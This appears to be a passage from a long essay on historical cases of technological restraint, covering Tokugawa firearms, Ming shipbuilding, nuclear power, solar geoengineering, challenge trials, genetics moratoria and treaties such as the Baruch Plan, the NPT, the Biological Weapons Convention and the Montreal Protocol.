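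Japan still had plenty of guns. The historian David Howell shows in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that they were common in the countryside, where the authorities treated them as farm tools for driving off boar and other animals. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. But after the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major battle for about two centuries, so its gunsmiths had little reason to copy the improvements that European armies were paying for.

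Maas's 250 years is therefore roughly the length of the Tokugawa peace. Kelly gives no dates for his century, and no period of complete prohibition matches it. "Restriction" is more accurate than "ban", and Japan is a better example of a government controlling who may own a technology than of one eliminating it.

### Ships in Ming China

Kelly also says on The Technium that Ming China outlawed "exploration sailing ships" for three centuries. The dynasty lasted only 276 years, from 1368 to 1644, and its most famous voyages took place during a ban. The first Ming emperor had forbidden private overseas trade by 1371, but the state could still build any ships it wanted. Between 1405 and 1433, the court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa, with what may have been the largest wooden ships in the world.

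Zheng He's voyages ended because the Ming court stopped paying for them. Edward Dreyer's history *Zheng He* (2007) treats them as displays of power meant to bring foreign rulers into China's tribute system, rather than as exploration. They were expensive, many officials disliked them, and the Mongols to the north were a more pressing threat. Their end was therefore more like the cancellation of the nuclear aircraft than a ban. Later Ming governments restricted the building of large private ships, but enforcement varied along a long coast where many people made their living from the sea.

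In 1567, after decades of smuggling and pirate raids, the court allowed private merchants to trade overseas from a port in Fujian, on the south-east coast. The general ban had been law for 196 years, but it was effective for much less time. The next dynasty banned sea trade again in 1661, this time to cut off supplies to an enemy based on Taiwan, and lifted the ban in 1684 after that enemy surrendered.

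### Bans and rivals

Japan and China had no strong rivals for most of the time these restrictions lasted. Japan could neglect its guns because no foreign army threatened it and the shoguns had subdued their opponents at home. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. Ming China could do without a great fleet because no other navy was a serious threat in 1433. But its ban on private trade failed because of smuggling, long before a European fleet could challenge China. Even without strong rivals abroad, a government may fail to enforce a ban if its own subjects profit from breaking it.

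The American ban met little resistance for a different reason. It also applied to Concorde, so it gave foreign manufacturers no advantage, and after 1971 there was no American supersonic airliner for it to ground. Pressure to lift it grew when American companies had new designs to sell. Trump's order was called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", and the FAA decided not to wait for the United Nations' aviation agency, which did not expect to finish its own standard for quieter booms until 2031.

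## Which valuable technologies have been held back?

London's electric cabs and the American nuclear aircraft had little value by the time they ended. Technologies that promised large benefits but were held back for safety or ethical reasons are a better test of whether people can refuse a technology. AI Impacts gives three examples: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that infect volunteers. Genetics adds three more. Scientists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and many governments ban cloning a person or starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo.

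| Technology | What stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | What went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Growth in the United States; all generation in Italy and Germany | Regulators, voters and governments | US: almost no construction starts from 1978 to 2013. Italy: since 1990. Germany: since 2023 | France, China and others kept building |
| Solar geoengineering | Outdoor research, and so deployment | Scientists, campaigners and local authorities | Publishing: until 2006. Most experiments: still | Computer modelling; a start-up's balloons |
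| Covid challenge trials | One method of testing vaccines | Companies and health officials | About a year | A British study from March 2021 |
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | The scientists themselves | July 1974 to February 1975 | Other gene-splicing work |
| Human reproductive cloning | Use, but not all research | Governments | Since 1997 | Cloned animals; cloned human embryos for stem cells |
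| Germline editing | Pregnancies, but not all research | Governments and scientific bodies | No end date | Three children in China |

### Nuclear power

Rich countries with access to the same reactors have made opposite choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, while Italy generates no nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) therefore treats it as a temptation that some countries resisted and others did not.

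The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. Local protests led to the cancellation of a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964, and campaigners built national organisations from such protests. Federal regulators then added stricter safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American utilities have finished only two of the reactors they have begun since 1978, both at Vogtle in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024.

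Accidents explain less of the slowdown in nuclear construction than people tend to assume. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then, demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The accidents did reduce public support, though not permanently. In CBS News polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in 1977, 46% soon after Three Mile Island, and 34% after Chernobyl in 1986. Approval had recovered to 57% by 2008, then fell to 43% after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Gallup, which asks a different question, found 61% in favour of nuclear energy in 2025.

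In Italy and Germany, nuclear accidents led directly to political decisions. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan a few months after Fukushima. In 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor, and the last three shut down in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of Germany's reactors led to $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution. The benefit from avoiding waste and the risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year.

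AI Impacts' estimate for the United States is larger and less certain. It is based on moving a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear plants that generate it for $20 less per megawatt-hour. That would save $16 billion a year directly and avoid about $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 deaths from air pollution. But the $20 saving depends on American plants becoming far cheaper, for instance by matching South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter of American ones. The benefits also depend on replacing coal, and natural gas has taken over much of coal's share since 2010. If nuclear power replaced gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and the number of deaths avoided would be about 2,000.

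People also dispute how much of the rise in nuclear costs came from safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Joule*, attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers, although changing rules may have been one reason workers needed so much supervision. People also disagree about whether the rules are too strict. Many critics attack the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very small doses. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, answer those critics and argue that the current push to loosen nuclear regulation for the sake of AI endangers safety.

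National bans did little to stop nuclear power elsewhere. Reactors worldwide generated a record amount of electricity in 2024, and Italy imports nuclear power from France. Some of the restraint is also ending. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. The Kleinman Center's *An Atomic Solution to AI's Energy Needs* reports that technology companies that once shunned nuclear power are turning to it to run their data centres. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

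### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Its opponents have mostly prevented the research that would have to come before any industry, unlike the opponents of nuclear power, who were fighting an existing one.

For decades climate scientists published only one or two papers a year on solar geoengineering. That changed after 2006, when the Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that the idea deserved study. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. The dispute then moved to outdoor experiments. In Britain a project called SPICE planned to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high. The researchers cancelled the test in 2012, and Physics World's *geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*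 gives two of their reasons. They were tired of waiting, and some feared that a patent filed by people on the team would let opponents say that somebody was profiting.

Harvard's experiment, SCoPEx, got no further. The team wanted to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. It planned a first flight from Kiruna, Sweden, in 2021 to test the balloon without releasing anything, but suspended the flight after environmental groups and Indigenous communities objected. The team stopped work in August 2023, and its leader, Frank Keutsch, later dropped the experiment, according to *An Update on SCoPEx* by Harvard's Shaw and Stock. A city council in California shut down a third project, which sprayed sea-salt mist to make clouds brighter, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).

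Such small trials could hardly have harmed anyone, and opponents mostly objected for other reasons. The HOME Alliance, a coalition that campaigns against geoengineering, argued that SCoPEx was meant to make the technology respectable and that polluters would use it as an excuse to keep polluting. Large-scale use would also carry a physical risk. The particles soon fall out of the air, so temperatures could rise sharply if spraying stopped suddenly, as Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* explains.

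AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering by spraying would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain a net $10 billion or so a year. A coastal city could protect itself more cheaply with sea walls, and an oil company might barely break even. The incentive for any one of them to spray is therefore at most about a hundredth of the global benefit.

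The study also says confidently that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, which is hard to know. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that climate models consistently show spraying could start to cool the planet within months, but their results differ on whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall. A government may therefore hold back out of self-interest alone, because it cannot predict the effect on its own harvests.

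Restraint on solar geoengineering has weakened since AI Impacts finished its study in 2023. The start-up Make Sunsets had begun releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022. Mexico announced a ban, and the company moved its business to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". It was still trading in December 2026, with revenue of $10,328 the month before, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). Stardust, a more serious company, has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and hopes to sell the system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). If governments buy it, a private company will capture part of the technology's value.

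Solar geoengineering is also receiving public money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £57 million to it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. ARIA lists five outdoor experiments among its projects, one of which would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back. In April, however, ARIA (2026) had not confirmed a British site for any outdoor experiment, and each must pass an environmental assessment and consultation with local people. Funding for the field almost tripled in 2025, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts this turnout with a call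 to end public funding that hundreds of researchers had signed only a few years earlier.

Solar geoengineering has also gained new opponents. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned both research and deployment since 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* partly blames misinformation for the bans. Legislators in 38 American states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification, according to the University of Houston (2026). Governments have twice proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly but adopted neither.

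### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary final-stage vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. In a challenge trial they infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and less time. Researchers have run dozens of these trials for diseases such as malaria, cholera and influenza. In 2020 some ethicists proposed using them for Covid vaccines, and 38,000 people offered to take part.

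AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months earlier. It assumes the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and caused 1.1–1.4 million deaths there, and spreads these losses evenly over 25 months. Two months' share is $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. Worldwide, the share is trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of deaths or more. A second method, which compares American deaths in the years before and after the vaccines arrived, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved from having vaccines two months earlier. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study, which estimates that the trials could have saved between one and eight months.

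The two-month figure requires researchers to have finished preparing by July 2020. They would have had to grow the virus to medical standards, find a dose that made people only mildly ill, and get approval. AI Impacts says this usually takes 12 to 18 months and has never seemed possible in fewer than eight. The first proposals came in March 2020, so eight months of preparation would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. To be ready by July, researchers would have had to cut those eight months in half, or skip the preparation and expose volunteers directly to sick people, an option AI Impacts calls very speculative.

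The history supports this doubt. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, found that Johnson & Johnson and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each paid for a laboratory strain of the virus in 2020, but neither strain was ready in time to help. The American government was also spending $18 billion to speed up vaccines by other means, and infections were so common that ordinary trials finished quickly. In Rosenheck's account, companies and health officials made the important decisions, and they chose the conventional route mostly because they expected it to be faster. AI Impacts instead blames the review boards that judge whether medical research is ethical. Ethics did play a part in Rosenheck's account, because the NIH worried that a volunteer's death would damage public trust in vaccines.

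Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions of dollars in extra profit by launching two months earlier, but they might instead have gained little, since people would still have wanted the vaccine two months later.

Britain went ahead, with £33.6 million from its government. Researchers began infecting volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had approved the first vaccines. The researchers chose people so young and healthy that the estimated risk of death was 1 in 250,000. They wanted to learn about the disease and have a method ready for testing later vaccines.

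### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on putting DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next, so the organisers could satisfy the condition for ending the pause themselves. Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the pause.

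In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume recombinant DNA experiments under safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for riskier work researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

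In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco broke the rules by copying the rat insulin gene with bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the results. The guidelines did not cover private companies, though most said they would follow them. The pause itself held back very little research, since it affected a narrow range of work for seven months. The first big company in the field, Genentech, opened in 1976, and American regulators approved insulin made by its method in 1982. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can organise a short pause, but it doesn't show whether they would have kept to a long one.

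### Cloned and gene-edited people

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Britain made cloning people a crime in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005 by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although several states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration says anyone attempting it would need its permission.

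Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in 2002 but never produced evidence. However, people have had little reason to clone a child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, many cloned animals have died young, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. Cloning work that did seem valuable continued. Scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and companies clone pets and horses.

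Germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change, could be more valuable. It might spare families a serious genetic disease. But most couples at risk can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so the medical benefit lost so far is probably small. Enhancing people would be a stronger temptation than preventing disease, if anyone knew how to do it safely. Grace thinks countries could become more competitive by genetically modifying people, and finds it notable that they barely try even though they have never explicitly agreed not to.

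There has been some agreement against making inheritable changes to the human genome. A 1997 Council of Europe convention forbids its members to make them. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create a gene-edited child until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui nevertheless announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. Many scientists condemned him within days. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

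China later tightened its law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the FDA's budget to stop the agency from considering applications for trials using edited embryos. Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it. Still, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, with OpenAI's Sam Altman among its backers. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed that the technique was safe.

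### How restraint held

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the three AI Impacts studies, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). Korzekwa warns that some of these lessons are speculative. The genetics cases provide a partial test, because he did not use those cases to form his ideas.

Korzekwa gives most weight to social norms, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would risk its survival as well as a fine, and an oil executive who paid for geoengineering would look like "a Bond movie villain". Cloning and germline editing fit this well. The condemnation of He Jiankui was so strong that no other scientist is known to have followed him, even in countries without a clear ban. But the norm failed to deter He himself, who knew about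 it and expected the world to admire him. His breach resulted in three gene-edited children, but norms offer weaker protection when a single breach would be a catastrophe.

He also thinks that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, since politicians and the public defer to them. Asilomar is the clearest example of the six cases. A letter from 11 people stopped a line of research worldwide, because few laboratories had the skills and most depended on public grants. Scientists can also use this influence to end restraint, as Crutzen did with his article. Cloning is a partial exception, because politicians reacted to Dolly before scientists had organised any response.

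Another of Korzekwa's explanations is that regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, get little credit if it goes well, and aren't penalized for delay. Grace gives an example from outside the AI Impacts studies, in which the FDA kept strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. The NIH, by contrast, began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1978, when no accident had happened, and exempted most experiments within a few years. It was also the main funder of the research, so it had something to lose from delay. That fits Korzekwa's view that regulators are most cautious when they don't share in the benefits. But the NIH funded vaccine research in 2020 and still avoided challenge trials. The risk of an identifiable volunteer dying may have mattered more than who stood to gain.

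The last mechanism is lost learning, which AI Impacts blames for keeping nuclear plants expensive after opponents slowed their construction. The evidence is mixed, since construction costs have risen since 1970 in most countries that AI Impacts plots, including France, which kept building, with South Korea the exception. Geoengineering is a better example, because opponents say it hasn't been shown to be safe but oppose the experiments needed to show it. Challenge trials fit too, because having tested methods and facilities ready would have shortened the preparations in 2020.

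In genetics the mechanism hardly worked. The bans apply to pregnancies, and researchers kept learning from animals, embryos they never implanted, and patients whose edited cells their children cannot inherit. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, and in 2023 British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease. Cloning and heritable gene editing are now much closer to working in people than they were when governments banned them, so the bans depend more on people continuing to support them.

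## When have states agreed to give up a technology?

Rival governments have agreed to give up biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and most governments have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Compliance has varied widely. Countries have stopped making nearly all of the ozone-destroying chemicals, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a ban.

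### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body and eventually give up its weapons. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. After Hiroshima, many scientists and officials came to agree with him, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control.

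Robert Oppenheimer and four other consultants designed the American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They didn't think inspectors could police national atomic programmes. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), they instead wanted a UN authority to own the raw materials and run every dangerous plant, while countries kept their power stations under licence. Inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would know that a country was cheating, without having to work out what the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

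President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added it. His speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no country should be able to veto the punishment.

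The order of the steps also favoured the United States. An early survey of uranium would have revealed Soviet resources, but the Americans would have kept making bombs until the whole system was working. They could have learned Soviet secrets and then pulled out, losing little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its research and its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

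The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order five days later. He proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain.

The Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further.

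Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Papers from his archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for international inspections. He probably did so to look reasonable, since one of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checks at all. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

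American support was also shallow. Officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. An American intelligence report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one within months.

Even with more trusting leaders, any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off between verification and secrecy is why arms control is rare.

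Still, the United States made it official policy to give up the most powerful weapon in the world while it was the only country that had it, less than a year after first using it. This is evidence that such offers are politically possible. Baruch's terms make the offer less impressive, because the United States would have given up little until everyone else had complied.

### Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons

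China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and pushed them to cooperate. They led negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Countries that had already tested a weapon could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. Unlike Baruch's proposal, which asked the Soviet Union to give up its chance of building a bomb, the NPT let both superpowers keep their weapons.

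In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel and several other countries stayed out, and members could legally come close to building a weapon. Governments added stronger measures after India tested a bomb in 1974. Countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed on which exports needed safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies who stayed non-nuclear and pressured those who wavered. The UN later imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

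The inspections took longer to improve. According to the history page of Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the IAEA relies on the method that the consultants of 1946 had rejected. At first its inspectors mostly checked the materials that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some experts later judged that Iraq might have been within a year of a test. The IAEA then began looking for hidden sites as well, and about 140 countries have accepted a protocol that gives its inspectors more access.

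Researchers disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Sceptics say that countries joined because they didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* considers this objection seriously but concludes that the treaty probably did restrain some members, since inspections exposed cheating and gave other governments grounds to act. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe a world without the treaty. The Rising Powers Initiative describes a statistical study which found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting a weapons programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up.

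The treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, despite a large American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. The total has since fallen by about four fifths, to 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames that failure on the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

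Dozens of countries have joined a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported on 5 December that the treaty's members ended their first review conference with a joint declaration.

### Why governments gave up their nuclear programmes

Most of the 31 states that Bleek counts as having explored nuclear weapons never built any, and some may never have wanted to. Ariel Levite, a former official of Israel's atomic energy commission, argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) that intelligence agencies and scholars often mistook other nuclear activity for an attempt to get the bomb. If so, counts of abandoned programmes exaggerate how often governments have given up pursuing nuclear weapons.

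Other governments did want nuclear weapons but stopped pursuing them for different reasons. Sweden worked on a bomb for about two decades, but its armed forces came to see that it would take money they needed for aircraft and other conventional weapons. South Korea began a programme in the early 1970s, when American troops were leaving, and backed down after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Taiwan gave up in 1988, when American officials made it close a research reactor after one of its nuclear scientists defected. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry after returning to civilian rule, and in 1991 set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

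A civilian nuclear industry can make this kind of pressure more effective. Miller (2017) finds in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that countries with nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Their plants give them more of the skills needed to build weapons, but also make them easier to spy on and more vulnerable to sanctions.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Its apartheid government had feared communist influence in Angola and Mozambique after they became independent in 1975, according to CFR's *Why Countries Acquire and Abandon Nuclear Bombs*. By 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was in decline. President F. W. de Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and ordered officials to take apart the country's six bombs. Some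 historians add that white leaders did not want a black government to inherit the weapons.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union had left on their territory. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* does not count them as former nuclear powers, because they never had operational control of the weapons. Ukraine received assurances in 1994 that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya surrendered its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. Governments that know of these cases will want better guarantees before they give up something valuable.

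### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and Joy later cited the decision as evidence that countries can renounce a powerful technology. American officials thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, which are slow to act and hard to control. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and, with Britain and the Soviet Union, sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on germs for medicine and defence.

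The negotiators left inspections out of the treaty. British officials, who had proposed the ban, doubted that inspectors could reliably find weapons that a small laboratory could make with ordinary medical equipment, and the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

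The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to be making vaccines and other medical products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of them believed that the United States was secretly doing the same.

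In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed in *Science* two years later that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

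The treaty's members spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defence work. The same conflict between openness and security had hurt the Baruch Plan, though this time it was the Americans who objected.

Despite the Soviet breach, the treaty may have discouraged other governments from pursuing biological weapons, and few are thought to have done so since the ban. But for nearly two decades other members could not tell a country that had disarmed from one running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

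### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful agreement to give up a technology concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

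In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then tightened the schedule several times as the evidence improved. Rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every UN member has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

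Scientific agreement helped, though it was incomplete when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Most researchers accepted that CFCs could damage ozone, but they had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic hole. In March 1988, a panel led by NASA linked CFCs to the ozone losses. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop producing them.

A few large chemical companies made most CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate, and those companies could expect to sell the replacements. Many substitutes were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often credit the treaty's success to their availability. DuPont had slowed its research in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them. Edward Parson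 argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty's expert panels then sped up the change by working out, industry by industry, how users could manage without CFCs. Consumers gave up very little, since they could still have refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them, so a country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers among members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change.

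The United States would probably have gained from the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals even if it had acted alone. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American officials expected the limits to cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government that expects such a return has little reason to cheat or to wait for its rivals.

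Some producers evaded the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Another team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The treaty relies mainly on countries' own reports, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, so scientists could check those reports without governments' consent.

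### Comparing the agreements

| Agreement | Military value of the technology | Substitutes | Producers at the time | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | None | One country | International ownership and inspection, never tried | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very high | A nuclear ally's protection, for some | Five countries had tested weapons | Inspections, much stricter since the 1990s | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
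| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | A few governments, though many could have started | None | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
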